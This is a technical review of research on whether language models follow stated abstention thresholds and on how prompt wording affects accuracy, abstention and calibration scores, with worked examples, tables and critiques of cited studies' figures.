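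Suppose a model's chances of being right on four questions are 95, 80, 60 and 30 percent. It should decline none at a threshold of 0, one at 0.5, two at 0.75 and three at 0.9. Its abstention rate should therefore rise from 0 to 75 percent, although its knowledge stays the same. On this view, a score that changes with the scoring rule is working as intended.

The preprint calls this ability "behavioral calibration". A tester can check it by comparing right and wrong answers at several thresholds, without requiring the model to state a probability. Kalai and colleagues consider ordinary calibration error a poor substitute, because a model that gives only wrong answers, each with zero confidence, has a calibration error of zero.

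### Four leading models under a stated rule

In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on SimpleQA. They first asked the questions without a scoring rule, then added one with a threshold of 0, 0.5, 0.75 or 0.9. They mainly wanted to find out which kind of scoring would encourage developers to adopt a simple safeguard, in which a model answers twice and abstains if the answers disagree.

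Without a stated rule, the safeguard lowered overall accuracy by 3 to 13 points, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. With a stated one-point penalty for errors, it raised every model's score, by 0.03 to 0.12. It also appeared to help slightly when there was no penalty, but for that test the researchers changed the procedure so that the model picked the better of its two answers and never abstained.

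The experiment also tests compliance. The table gives the average score per question without the safeguard. A model that always abstains would score zero. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) reprints the scores for the two heavier penalties.

| Model | 1-point penalty, not stated | 1-point penalty, stated | 3-point penalty, stated | 9-point penalty, stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
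| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.43 | 0.46 | −0.05 | −1.50 |
| GPT-5 | 0.05 | 0.18 | −0.31 | −1.34 |
| Grok 4 | 0.02 | 0.22 | −0.17 | −1.19 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.07 | 0.14 | −0.20 | −1.01 |

The first two columns use the same scoring and differ only in whether the prompt stated it. Stating the one-point penalty improved every model's score, so the models made some use of the rule. Kalai and colleagues also report that abstention rose with the threshold "in all cases but one".

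However, the models abstained far too little. With the heavier penalties, all four would have scored better by declining every question. The scores also limit how often their answers could have been right. If *C* is the share of all questions that Gemini 3 Pro answered correctly under the nine-point penalty and *W* is the share it got wrong, then *C* − 9*W* = −1.50. Gemini got 71 percent right when told never to abstain. If the stricter rule did not increase that share, *C* was at most 0.71. At that value, *W* is 0.246 and 74 percent of the answers it gave were right. A smaller *C* would make that percentage lower. The same calculation gives limits between 71 and 74 percent for the other three models, although all four were told to answer only when they were at least 90 percent likely to be right.

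Kalai and colleagues attribute the negative scores to overconfidence. A model that wrongly estimated its chance of being right at 95 percent would be following the rule when it answered. But a model with accurate confidence estimates that gave too little weight to the threshold could get the same score.

### The line that names the reply

Moon designed an experiment to distinguish following a threshold from merely abstaining more. The 12 main models are small, with 3 to 8 billion parameters. They are saved versions (checkpoints) from three stages in the training of the open models OLMo 2, OLMo 3, Tulu 3 and SmolLM3. Moon gave them 500 questions from TriviaQA and PopQA, with the same rule Kalai and colleagues used. In half of the conditions, the prompt also included the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'."

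At a threshold of 75 percent, this line raised the average abstention rate from 20 to 91 percent. With the line in place, raising the threshold from 50 to 90 percent lowered the rate by only 0.8 points. Without the line, the same increase lowered it by 5.5 points, although the rule requires more abstention at higher thresholds.

Stating a rule with a 50 percent threshold did raise abstention, from 4 to 24 percent without the extra line and from 54 to 93 percent with it. The rule seems to have worked as a general hint to be cautious, whatever the number.

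Moon also tried other instructions at the 75 percent threshold and one with no threshold. The table includes the original rule, with and without the extra line, for comparison.

| Instruction | Gives the words for abstaining? | Average abstention rate |
|---|---|---|
| Original rule, with a request to use few words | No | 9% |
| Answer only if more than 75% sure, otherwise abstain | No | 10% |
| Original rule | No | 20% |
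| Errors cost 3 points and "I don't know" earns 0 | Yes | 24% |
| Reply "I don't know" if below 75%, with the points for each reply | Yes | 35% |
| Say "I don't know" if you do not know (no threshold) | Yes | 55% |
| Original rule, with the "I abstain" line | Yes | 91% |

Every instruction that gave the model words for abstaining produced more abstention than any instruction that did not. Simply permitting the model to say "I don't know" had a larger effect than five of the six instructions with a 75 percent threshold. The "I abstain" line both supplies a reply and forbids any other text. The request for brevity lowered abstention, which suggests that the line's limit on length isn't what raised it.

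Some individual models show much larger differences than the averages. The final version of OLMo 3 answered 2.4 percent of questions when the prompt told it to reply "I don't know" below 75 percent confidence, and 92.8 percent when told to answer only if more than 75 percent sure. These figures count a reply as an abstention only if its first sentence declares one. The instructions differ in more than phrasing, because only the first supplies a reply and lists the scoring points. But both state the same threshold, so a model that followed it would have answered about the same questions under each.

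One objection is that a model that already abstains on 93 percent of questions has little room to abstain more. Moon replies that even without the extra line, when the model had plenty of room, it did not abstain more as the threshold rose. In addition, four other models, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, abstained on only 38 to 66 percent of questions with the line, and raising the threshold added at most 3.4 percentage points.

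A model that abstains heavily at every threshold could even be following the rule, if it believed it had less than a 50 percent chance of being right on nearly every question. With the line and a 50 percent threshold, the final OLMo 3 declined 483 of 500 questions. Its best guesses were right on 32 percent of those, so declining them all was better than answering them all. But a model with a good estimate of its own chances would have found many questions worth answering. On average across the 12 checkpoints, a method based on P(True) selected 46 percent of the questions to answer at this threshold, and 71 percent of those answers were right.

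The line made the models abstain selectively. At the 75 percent threshold, they answered only 9 percent of the questions but got 84 percent of those right, compared with 47 percent when they had to answer everything. Their average score rose from well below that of always abstaining to slightly above it. A tester who looked only at the abstention rate and the score might conclude that the models were following the rule. To see that they were not, the tester has to change only the threshold in the prompt.

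### Decisions that no fixed belief can explain

A model that follows the rule can't decline a question at a 75 percent threshold and then answer it at 90 percent, unless the new threshold has changed its belief about the answer. Moon looked for such reversals across five thresholds from 50 to 99 percent. Without the extra line, the share of questions with at least one reversal averaged 13.5 percent, ranging from 1.4 percent in one OLMo 2 checkpoint to 40.1 percent in the final OLMo 3.

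A low share of contradictions doesn't show that a model follows the scoring rule, because a model that nearly always answers or nearly always abstains has few chances to contradict itself. The OLMo 2 checkpoint abstained on only about 3 percent of questions at the 75 percent threshold. With the "I abstain" line, the share fell to between 0.2 and 7.6 percent mostly because the models seldom answered. Moon also checked only three thresholds with that line.

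Some reversals may come from nearly tied decisions, which a small change to the prompt could change. When Moon sampled five replies per question from the final OLMo 3, all five agreed on whether to answer for only 45 percent of questions. The main experiment always took the most probable next token, so random sampling can't directly explain its reversals. But the disagreement among the sampled replies suggests that OLMo 3 had no strong tendency to answer or abstain on many questions.

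### When the prompt supplies the probability

A model might ignore the threshold because it can't estimate its own chance of being right. To test this, Moon used prompts that gave a model its own earlier answer to one of 50 questions, the probability that the answer was correct, and the rule. The model then chose between giving the answer and abstaining. If the stated probability was 70 percent, for example, it should have given the answer at a threshold of 50 percent and abstained at 90.

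Moon's measure compares how much a model's choices changed when the rule required a change with how much they changed when it did not. Perfect compliance scores 1, and ignoring the threshold scores 0. The 12 checkpoints averaged 0.037. A model whose choices shifted gradually around the correct thresholds would score only 0.22, but the fitted thresholds also moved too little. As the required threshold rose from 50 to 90 percent, the stated probability at which the model was equally likely to answer or abstain rose from 55 to 68 percent in the final OLMo 3 and fell in the final Tulu 3.

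This is partly because some models did not fully accept the probability stated in the prompt, rather than because they failed to apply the rule. Tulu 3 and SmolLM3 gave roughly as much weight to their own P(True) as to the stated probability. The final Tulu 3's score rose from 0.05 to 0.48 when the prompt described a quiz in general terms and contained no real question. It could evidently compare a probability with a threshold, but mostly failed to do so when the prompt included an actual answer.

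Two larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, scored 0.46 and 0.31 with real questions. But when they had to judge their own chances of being correct, with the "I abstain" line in the prompt, raising the threshold from 50 to 90 percent increased their abstention by only 3.4 and 2.6 points. Their success with a supplied probability therefore did not carry over to ordinary questions.

### Leading models and small ones

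Moon also gave the final version of each small model 200 questions from SimpleQA Verified. All four scored below zero at thresholds of 75 and 90 percent, as the leading models had on the original SimpleQA. None of the small models abstained detectably more at 90 percent than at 75. In Kalai and colleagues' tests, the leading models usually abstained more as the threshold rose, but still too little.

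This difference may not show in the total score. At the 75 percent threshold, the final OLMo 3 scored −0.36, close to GPT-5's −0.31. All 24 answers it gave were wrong, and it avoided a worse score only by declining the other 176 questions. The two models were tested with different question sets and graders, but even allowing for that, they are not equally knowledgeable.

A good score doesn't prove that a model followed the rule either. OLMo 2 32B scored 0.33 on Moon's main questions at the 75 percent threshold, well above the zero for always abstaining. But its abstention rate was 40, 36 and 37 percent at thresholds of 50, 75 and 90 percent, so changing the threshold had no visible effect. It scored well at 75 percent because its usual abstention rate happened to suit that threshold.

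Model size may explain part of the contrast with the leading models. In three families, Moon found that the larger model responded more to the threshold when the prompt supplied the probability. But Moon's largest models had only 32 billion parameters, and the leading models also differ from the small ones in their training and in how much they reason before answering. Kalai and colleagues did not repeat Moon's wording tests on the leading models, though they ran a small trial in which stating the rule as a penalty instead of a reward seemed to make little difference. It is therefore unclear whether an "I abstain" line would affect those models more than the threshold does.

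Moon reviews earlier studies that also found weak responses to stated stakes. Wu and colleagues' *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* (2025) gave leading models multiple-choice questions with stated rewards and penalties. The models declined more often as the penalty grew, but not often enough to get the best score. They chose better when the researchers posed the decision by itself or split the task into answering, estimating confidence and calculating the expected score. Tulu 3's success with the abstract quiz fits this result.

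*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang and colleagues, 2026) used a test called RiskEval and found that abstention stayed nearly flat across penalties. Scores improved when the researchers themselves applied the threshold to the models' stated confidence, so that confidence was informative enough to guide better decisions, but the models did not use it that way. *Honesty over Accuracy* (Mohamadi and colleagues, 2025) found a partial response to penalties in the prompt. Kumaran and colleagues also found a partial response, with GPT-4o abstaining on 47 percent of questions even at a stated threshold of 10 percent.

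In *I-CALM*, Zong and colleagues found that the reward for abstaining had far more effect than the penalty for errors. Some of this difference is rational. If an abstention earns *a* and an error costs *L*, a model should answer when

$$p > \frac{a+L}{1+L}$$

With no reward for abstaining and a penalty of 1, this threshold is 0.5. Adding 0.1 to the reward raises it to 0.55, while adding 0.1 to the penalty raises it only to about 0.52. A model that calculates correctly should therefore respond more to changes in the reward. However, the models Moon tested hardly responded to the reward's size, and Moon suggests that the two studies agree if offering any reward matters more than its size. A prompt can also have a large effect on abstention without stating any stakes. Zong and colleagues nearly stopped Llama-3-8B from answering by permitting it to say "I don't know".

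### Applying the threshold outside the prompt, or training for it

Moon also tried having a program, instead of the model, decide when to abstain. The model gave its best guess, and Moon used graded answers to convert its P(True) into an estimated probability that the guess was right. The program released the guess only if this estimate exceeded the threshold. Coverage fell as the threshold rose, as it should, from 46 percent at a threshold of 50 percent to 17 percent at 75 and 4 percent at 90. This method scored clearly better than the prompt with the "I abstain" line at the 50 percent threshold, but there was no clear difference at 75 percent.

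The method guarantees that coverage won't rise as the threshold rises, but the estimates can still be wrong. When Moon fitted the conversion on TriviaQA and used it on PopQA, the program released 29 percent of answers at the 75 percent threshold and scored worse than always abstaining. A tester who moves the rule out of the prompt therefore needs to fit the conversion on graded answers to questions like those in the test.

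Training could instead teach a model to follow the number in the prompt. Moon trained the final OLMo 3 on examples that paired a stated threshold of 50 or 90 percent with an answer or a refusal, depending on the model's estimated chance of being right. The model then answered 31 percent of questions when the threshold was 50 percent but only 17 percent when it was 30 percent, although it should have answered more at the lower threshold. The same training worked better on Qwen2.5-7B, raising its score from −0.054 to 0.088 at a 75 percent threshold, which it had not seen in training. Mohamadi and colleagues had more success training a separate model for each penalty than training one model to respond to all of them.

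OLMo 3 also improved when Moon trained it on four thresholds instead of two. It answered 64 percent of questions at a threshold of 30 percent, 27 percent at 50 and 5 percent at 75, and almost never reversed a decision. But its learned abstention depended on the wording used in training. When Moon put "Keep your reply to a few words" before the question, the share it answered at the 75 percent threshold rose from 5 to 93 percent.

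## The view that honesty measures are no more fragile than accuracy

Accuracy can move by tens of points when a tester changes something as small as a colon, and some of that movement comes from how the tester scores the replies. Abstention can also look very fragile, as when one request for brevity raises the share of questions that OLMo 3 answers from 5 to 93 percent. But confidence often stays steady when a tester paraphrases a prompt without changing what it asks for. If accuracy is generally this sensitive and confidence generally this steady, there is little reason to single out measures of honesty as unstable.

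### How far accuracy moves

The best-known evidence that accuracy is unstable comes from *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (2023), in which Sclar, Choi and colleagues changed only the layout of prompts. They wrote rules to generate layouts with different separators, spacing, capitalization and option numbering, and applied these layouts to 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks. For each task they recorded the spread, which is the accuracy of the best layout minus that of the worst.

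GPT-3.5's accuracy had a median spread of 6.4 points across 320 prompt layouts. The spread was at least 14.8 points on a quarter of the tasks and reached 56.2 on one. LLaMA-2-70B, an open model, had a median spread of 17.1 points and a maximum of 87.6. In one task, removing the colons after the labels "passage" and "answer" raised accuracy from 4.3 to 82.6 percent.

These models are now several generations old. The spread is also the gap between the highest and lowest accuracy, so it grows as the tester tries more layouts. If the accuracies under 320 layouts followed a normal distribution, the highest and lowest would typically be almost six standard deviations apart. A spread of 6.4 points would then mean a standard deviation of about 1.1 points. On the median task, switching GPT-3.5 from one ordinary layout to another probably changed its accuracy by only a point or two.

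In *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs*, Polo, Xu and colleagues (2024) later found a similar mix of large and small effects on MMLU, a multiple-choice test with about 14,000 questions in 57 subjects. They tested 15 open models with 100 prompt templates. For most models, the spread between templates within a subject was about 10 points on average. Averaged over all subjects, scores differed relatively little between templates, and Llama-3-70B-Instruct came first with every template. Most models had no set of templates that worked best in every subject, so gains in some subjects offset losses in others. An average subject also has only about 250 questions, so 25 changed answers can move its score by 10 points.

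Running every question with 100 templates is expensive, so Polo and colleagues developed a cheaper method, PromptEval. It borrows a model from educational testing, in which the chance of a right answer depends on how well a template works and how hard the question is. In the simplest version,

$$P(\text{template } i \text{ gets question } j \text{ right}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_i-\beta_j)}}$$

where *θ* is higher for better templates and *β* is higher for harder questions. The tester runs a small sample of the possible combinations, fits these numbers and estimates the rest. On MMLU, this gave accurate estimates of the whole range of scores for the price of about two ordinary test runs. A tester could then report the median along with, say, the 5th percentile, which indicates what a user with an unlucky prompt would get. The method should also work for abstention, since a model either abstains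 or does not for each template and question, but Polo and colleagues used it only for accuracy and for ratings of reply quality.

### Scoring errors that look like changed answers

Sclar and colleagues' results had already suggested that the scoring method affects how much accuracy changes with prompt layout. When a reply had to begin with the exact expected answer, 24 percent of single layout changes moved accuracy by at least 5 points, compared with 11 percent when the software instead picked the valid answer to which the model assigned the highest probability.

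Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of the reported instability comes from such scoring rules. They tested seven models on six sets of questions, using 12 prompt templates for each set. One multiple-choice template specifies a reply of the form "I have chosen option [choice]", while another numbers the options from 1 to 4 and ends with "Response:". They first scored the results conventionally. For multiple-choice questions, they compared the probabilities the model assigned to the options, without having it write a reply. For questions about stories, they counted the words shared with the reference answer, so "Fifty years" earned only half credit when the reference answer was "50 years". They then had the models write replies and used another language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, to judge whether each reply matched the reference answer.

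On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Gemma-2's accuracy under conventional scoring ranged from 25 to 90 percent across templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the judge, the standard deviation was 0.5 points. The paper also gives a range of 17 points for the judged scores, but this must be an error, because 12 scores with that standard deviation can't span more than about 2.5 points. For Llama-2-7B-Chat, an older model, the standard deviation fell from 14.1 to 1.8 points, so the improvement doesn't depend on using recent models.

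The likely cause resembles what Kim and Kang found for token confidence. If a prompt asks for a reply that begins "I have chosen option", the model is unlikely to start with a bare letter, so the probabilities of the four letters may be a poor guide to which option it would choose. Token confidence is calculated from the same kind of probabilities, so some of its apparent fragility may also be measurement error.

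On MATH, a set of mathematics problems, the conventional software already recognized equivalent expressions and its scores were about as stable as the model judge's, so a judge isn't the only remedy. The judge also left some differences between templates. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, it raised the average rank correlation between templates for four open models from 0.15 to only 0.50, so the models' ranking still depended partly on the template.

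Steady averages can also hide changes on individual questions. To check the judge, Hua and colleagues had three students grade the answers to 50 questions from each set under all 12 templates. Only 73 percent of the questions received the same verdict, right or wrong, under every template. The figure was 52 percent on GPQA and 88 percent on SimpleQA. The SimpleQA figure may be high partly because the questions are difficult, since a question that a model always gets wrong counts as agreement.

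A model's answer can stay the same while much of what produces it changes. Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, split a model's log-odds for the right option into contributions from combinations of words in the question. They compared these contributions under pairs of equivalent templates. Even when the model chose the same option both times, most of the important contributions changed sign, more than doubled or fell by more than half. Among 50 open models, larger models and instruction-trained models were less sensitive by this measure. But these changes can cancel out, so they don't show that the model's confidence changed.

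The wording of the judge's prompt can also change results. In a separate experiment, Polo and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini rate the replies of four similar models using 100 versions of its instructions, and the ranking of the models changed under 36 percent of them. Rating overall quality leaves more room for interpretation than comparing a reply with a reference answer, and Hua and colleagues' judge agreed closely with the students. But the choice of judge still affected their results for Gemini 2.0 Flash on ARC-Challenge. The model's accuracy had a standard deviation of 2.0 points across templates when it judged its own answers and 0.5 when GPT-4o-mini judged them.

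### Detecting abstention

Testers need to recognize abstentions as well as correct answers, and many identify abstentions by searching for set phrases. Suppose a model declines 40 of 100 questions under each of two wordings. It writes "I don't know" 38 times under the first wording but only 22 times under the second, where its other refusals are sentences such as "There is no reliable record of the winner". A tester who searched for "I don't know" would conclude that abstention fell from 38 to 22 percent, although the model declined just as often. Some of the published differences in abstention could be errors of this kind.

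A model judge should catch most of the missed abstentions, but it may not stabilize abstention scores as much as it stabilizes accuracy. Xia and colleagues told their judge to treat "I'm pretty sure it's X" and "X" as equivalent and to ignore words that strengthen or weaken a claim. This helps when measuring accuracy because it removes differences in tone. But a judge of abstention needs those words to decide whether "I'm not certain, but it may have been Sugeno" is an answer or an abstention, and prompt wordings that produce different amounts of hedging will produce different numbers of these borderline cases. Hua and colleagues report no abstention rates, even for SimpleQA, whose official grading separates declined questions from wrong answers.

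Scoring errors can't explain the largest changes in abstention. In Kumaran and colleagues' test of stated thresholds, Gemma 3 27B had to reply with one of five numbers, including one for abstaining, so its replies were hard to misread. Paraphrases still raised its abstention rate from about a third to as much as 100 percent. That result is hard to reconcile with a general claim that paraphrasing doesn't affect abstention, although renaming the "Unknown" option in Ling and colleagues' logic problems changed abstention by only 2.5 points on average.

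### Confidence under paraphrase

The main evidence for steady confidence comes from Xia and colleagues, who tested ten ways of estimating confidence on up to 11 models and four sets of short factual questions. Their robustness score is one minus the average standard deviation of confidence across prompts with equivalent answers. It ranges from 0.5 to 1, because numbers between 0 and 1 can't have a standard deviation above 0.5. Mistral-123B's confidence on the question about the symbol Ti gets the lowest possible score.

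Verbalized confidence scored 0.986 when the request for an answer was reworded, which on this scale is about 3 percent of the way from perfect steadiness to the worst case. This supports the view that paraphrases matter little. When the request for confidence was varied, the score was 0.913, or about 17 percent of the way. That result mostly reflects new confidence scales and reply formats, and the effect was larger in smaller models, which had particular trouble choosing a phrase from a lettered list.

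How much a model's confidence varies with wording also depends on how confidence is measured. When asked at which electrode oxidation occurs, Qwen-14B gave equivalent answers under all ten wordings and stated a confidence of 0.95 each time. Its P(True) for the same answers was 1.00 under five wordings and 0.00 under the other five. This case is extreme, since P(True) had average robustness scores between 0.93 and 0.95 on the four question sets.

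The score includes only equivalent answers, so it leaves out many cases in which the wording mattered. On average, 36 percent of the prompts on PopQA produced an answer with a different meaning from the default one, as did 30 percent on Natural Questions, 14 percent on SciQ and 12 percent on TriviaQA. Paraphrasing therefore often affects answers as well as confidence, though a switch from one wrong answer to another leaves accuracy unchanged.

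The exclusions also bias the score upward. If every other prompt changes the answer to a question, only the default prompt's confidence remains. The standard deviation of a single number is zero, so the question counts as perfectly robust under the published formula.

Kale (2025), in *Look It Up*, ran a smaller check on two stronger models, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, using 100 factual questions and two versions of the confidence request. The first was to rate its confidence between 0 and 1, and the second was to accompany its answer with a confidence score in the same range. The scores from the two versions correlated at 0.85 for GPT-5 and 0.88 for Claude, and at 0.84 and 0.86 when the models could search the web.

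These correlations suggest that the wording did not greatly change which answers received high confidence, but they don't show whether it raised or lowered confidence overall. If the second wording had lowered every score by 0.2, the correlation would be exactly 1, yet a model that was perfectly calibrated under the first wording would understate its accuracy by 20 percentage points under the second. Kale gives only correlations for the two wordings, so the check can't rule out such a shift. It also has no repeat run with identical wording, which would show how much the scores vary when the wording stays the same.

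Some of Kale's other figures also call for caution. With web search, GPT-5 answered 90.7 percent of the main questions correctly, so even if it had been completely certain of every answer, its confidence would have exceeded its accuracy by only 9.3 points. Kale nevertheless reports an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.17, or 17 points, and attributes it to overconfidence, which could not produce an error that large on its own.

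### When steady confidence is uninformative

A confidence score can be steady because it doesn't depend on the answer. In the simulation by Xia and colleagues, each question has a difficulty *d* between 0 and 1, and each of its ten simulated answers is right with probability 1 − *d*. One method reports a confidence of 1 − *d* for every answer to a question. Its ECE is 0.01 and its AUROC is 0.83, so it looks well calibrated and informative. But it gives right and wrong answers to the same question the same confidence, so it can't help a user choose between them.

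To detect this problem, Xia and colleagues also measure sensitivity, which is how much more a method's confidence differs between answers with different meanings than between answers with the same meaning. This measure is unrelated to the *d′* of signal detection theory. The simulated method has a sensitivity of zero. The table gives average results for several real methods on SciQ, a set of science questions.

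| Method | Robustness to paraphrase | AUROC | Sensitivity to the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token confidence | 0.94 | 0.68 | 0.17 |
| Token confidence after Platt scaling | 0.99 | 0.68 | 0.04 |
| Verbalized confidence | 0.99 | 0.64 | 0.03 |
| P(True) | 0.95 | 0.73 | 0.18 |
| Attention score | 0.99 | 0.55 | 0.02 |
| SAPLMA | 0.89 | 0.75 | 0.21 |

The first two rows show that robustness can easily rise without any real improvement. Platt scaling adjusts token confidence to match accuracy on a set of graded answers. Here it also narrowed the range of scores, which reduced the differences between prompts. It did not change the ranking of answers, so AUROC stayed at 0.68. The same happened on the other three question sets.

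The last two rows cover methods that use the model's internal activity. The attention score, based on a summary of how the model relates the words it processes, was very steady but barely better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. SAPLMA, a small classifier that uses the model's internal state at the end of its answer, was the least robust method on every question set but had the highest AUROC on three of the four. Across all models and methods, greater robustness tended to go with lower AUROC (rank correlation −0.33).

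Verbalized confidence was among the methods least sensitive to prompt wording, but also among the least sensitive to the answer. Its high robustness is therefore weak evidence that models have a stable estimate of whether they are right. A fairer measure would compare variation between prompts with variation between questions. If a model states a confidence between 0.93 and 0.97 for every answer, an average standard deviation of 0.014 across paraphrases is about as large as the differences a user would rely on to tell good answers from bad ones.

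## Which moves more when accuracy, abstention and calibration are compared on one scale

A 10-point fall in accuracy, a tripled abstention rate and a robustness score of 0.986 are on different scales, so a tester has to convert them to a common scale before ranking them. The choice of conversion affects the ranking. In the same two test runs, abstention can look about four times as variable as accuracy or less than twice as variable, depending on whether the tester counts the questions a model declined or the ones it answered.

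### One model under two prompts

Suppose a model would get 400 of 1,000 questions right if it had to answer them all. Under prompt A it declines 100 questions, 10 of which it would have got right. Under the stricter prompt B it declines those 100 and another 400, and it would have got 120 of these 500 right.

| Score | Prompt A | Prompt B | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstention rate | 10% | 50% | +40 |
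| Overall accuracy | 39% | 28% | −11 |
| Attempted accuracy | 43.3% | 56% | +12.7 |
| Forced accuracy | 40% | 40% | 0 |

Abstention moved most, but in this example it could not have moved less than overall accuracy. Let Δ*r* be the increase in the abstention rate and *q* the share of the newly declined questions that the model would have got right. Overall accuracy then changes by

$$\Delta c = -q\,\Delta r$$

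Since *q* lies between 0 and 1, overall accuracy can't change by more than the abstention rate does. Here *q* is 110/400, or 0.275, and 0.275 × 40 gives the 11-point fall. In such a case, a finding that abstention is "more sensitive" than overall accuracy follows from arithmetic alone.

The rule holds only if the stricter prompt declines every question that the lenient one declines. If a third prompt declined a different 100 questions, 60 of which the model would have got right, the abstention rate would still be 10 percent, but overall accuracy would be 34 percent instead of 39. The model must also give the same answers under both prompts, but the accuracy spreads that Sclar and colleagues found show that layout alone can greatly change the answers, or at least their scores.

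The rule doesn't apply to attempted accuracy. If a very cautious model answers 20 of 1,000 questions and gets 10 right, declining the 10 it got wrong would raise its attempted accuracy from 50 to 100 percent but its abstention rate by only one percentage point.

### Calibration error can change while confidence stays the same

Expected calibration error (ECE) depends on accuracy as well as confidence. Suppose a model states a confidence of 0.75 for every answer and gets 70 percent right, so its ECE is 0.05. If a new wording lowers its accuracy to 60 percent while it still states 0.75, its ECE triples to 0.15. A model that always stated 0.55 would appear to improve after the same loss of accuracy, with its ECE falling from 0.15 to 0.05.

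ECE can change even when accuracy and every stated confidence stay the same. Suppose a model gives 50 answers with a confidence of 0.9 and 50 with a confidence of 0.5. If 45 of the first group and 25 of the second are right, accuracy is 70 percent and ECE is zero. If a new wording leaves the confidences unchanged but makes 35 right in each group, accuracy is still 70 percent, but ECE is 0.20. To find out whether wording affected a model's confidence, a tester therefore needs to see the confidences and which answers changed.

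### The Refusal Index

Pan and colleagues propose a Refusal Index which, like *d′*, measures how well a model chooses which questions to decline, regardless of how many it declines. It is the rank correlation, across questions, between the probability that the model declines and the probability that it would be wrong if it answered. The index is 1 when the model is always more likely to decline the questions it is more likely to get wrong, and 0 when declining is unrelated to difficulty.

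One test run shows whether a model declined each question but not how likely it was to decline, so Pan and colleagues estimate the index from their two passes. They count any refusals that remain in the second pass as wrong. The two passes sort the questions into four groups. Under prompt B in the example above, the model answers 280 questions correctly and 220 wrongly, and declines 120 that it would have got right and 380 that it would have got wrong.

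If declining had nothing to do with difficulty, prompt B would have declined only half of the 600 questions that the model can't answer correctly, or 300. To turn the excess into a correlation, the method gives each question two hidden scores, one for difficulty and one for the model's tendency to decline it. Each score has a normal distribution, and their correlation is *ρ*. The model gets the hardest 60 percent of questions wrong and declines the 50 percent with the highest tendency scores. The method then finds the *ρ* that puts 38 percent of questions in both groups, which is about 0.50, and converts it to a rank correlation:

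$$\text{Refusal Index} = \frac{6}{\pi}\arcsin\frac{\rho}{2}$$

This gives 0.48 for prompt B and 0.49 for prompt A. The two prompts are nearly identical on this measure, although one produces five times as many abstentions as the other.

Pan and colleagues assume that the distributions are normal. They support this by comparing the fit with three other kinds of dependence, and theirs fits best on average. But once the totals for declined and wrong questions are known, only one number in the four-group table is free, and some value of *ρ* will reproduce it exactly. A good fit is therefore guaranteed, so it is weak evidence for the assumption. A better test is whether the index stays steady when one model's abstention rate changes a lot.

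### Ratios, points and odds

Pan and colleagues ran this test on five open models with SimpleQA and the four system prompts described earlier. They measured how much each score varied using the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation across the four prompts divided by the mean. Averaged over the models, the coefficient was 0.39 for the abstention rate, 0.31 for overall accuracy, 0.19 for attempted accuracy and 0.09 for the Refusal Index.

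This order doesn't hold for every model. In Qwen2.5-72B and Qwen3-32B, overall accuracy varied about twice as much as abstention. The last two columns of the table give the paper's relative differences between the most and least cautious prompts, converted to points using each model's reported rates. The conversions are approximate because the paper rounds the rates to whole points and does not specify which prompt produced them.

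| Model | Variation in abstention | Variation in overall accuracy | Abstention rose by about | Overall accuracy fell by about |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-123B | 0.35 | 0.16 | 40 points | 8 points |
| Qwen3-235B (apparently; printed as "Qwen2-35B") | 0.47 | 0.22 | 34 points | 18 points |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.17 | 0.35 | 32 points | 4 points |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.19 | 0.35 | 37 points | 3 points |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.76 | 0.49 | 33 points | 7 points |

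Abstention moved more than overall accuracy in every model when measured in percentage points. The two exceptions appear only when each change is divided by the measure's mean. Qwen2.5-72B answered only about 5 percent of the questions correctly, so a fall of 4 points was most of its accuracy. It declined to answer about 74 percent, so a rise of 32 points was less than half of its usual rate.

Dividing by the mean also makes the result depend on whether the tester reports abstention or coverage, although the two contain the same information, since one is 100 percent minus the other. In the worked example, the coefficient of variation is 0.67 for abstention and 0.29 for coverage, compared with 0.16 for overall accuracy. For Qwen2.5-72B, it is 0.17 for abstention, about 0.48 for coverage and 0.35 for accuracy. Switching to coverage also reverses the order for Qwen3-32B, so neither model is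 really an exception to the pattern.

Comparing changes in percentage points has the opposite weakness, because the starting value limits how far each measure can move. A model that answers 5 percent of questions correctly can lose at most 5 points of overall accuracy, while its abstention rate could change by much more. Claude 3.5 Haiku declined 93 percent of the questions in Pan and colleagues' tests, so a stricter prompt could have raised its abstention rate by at most 7 points. A tester who compares changes in points should therefore choose moderately difficult questions and a starting prompt that produces a moderate abstention rate.

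Log-odds reduce both problems. The log-odds of a rate *p* are ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). On this scale, a change has the same size whether the tester counts declined or answered questions, and a change from 5 to 1 percent is larger than one from 50 to 46. In the worked example, the log-odds of abstention change by 2.2 and those of overall accuracy by 0.5. If the extremes in Pan and colleagues' tests lay at equal distances from each model's reported rate, the log-odds of abstention changed by about 1.6 to 1.9 and those of overall accuracy by about 0.5 to 1.1 in the four models other than Gemma, whose figures do not fit that assumption. Abstention moved more in all four, but in all except Qwen3-235B the ratio between the two changes was smaller in log-odds than in percentage points.

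The result is still weak evidence about ordinary rewording. Pan and colleagues wrote the four prompts, including their worked examples, to change how often models decline, so it is largely expected that abstention moved most. The study better supports the narrower claim that a strong push toward caution changes how many questions a model declines much more than how well it chooses which ones to decline.

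The average change in the index between the least and most cautious prompts was only 7 percent, partly because rises in some models canceled out falls in others. The index fell by 19 percent in Qwen3-235B and rose by 42 percent in Gemma-3-12B. Gemma's index is also poorly measured. The paper gives it as 0.25, with a 95 percent interval from −0.07 to 0.19, which doesn't contain the estimate.

The method also assumes that changing the prompt doesn't change the model's underlying answers. Pan and colleagues checked this by comparing questions that a model answered under two prompts, and found that both answers were right or both were wrong more than 90 percent of the time. This agreement is weaker evidence when the questions are very hard. Qwen3-32B got 12 percent of its attempted answers right, and at that rate the two results would match on 79 percent of questions even if right and wrong answers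 were distributed at random under each prompt.

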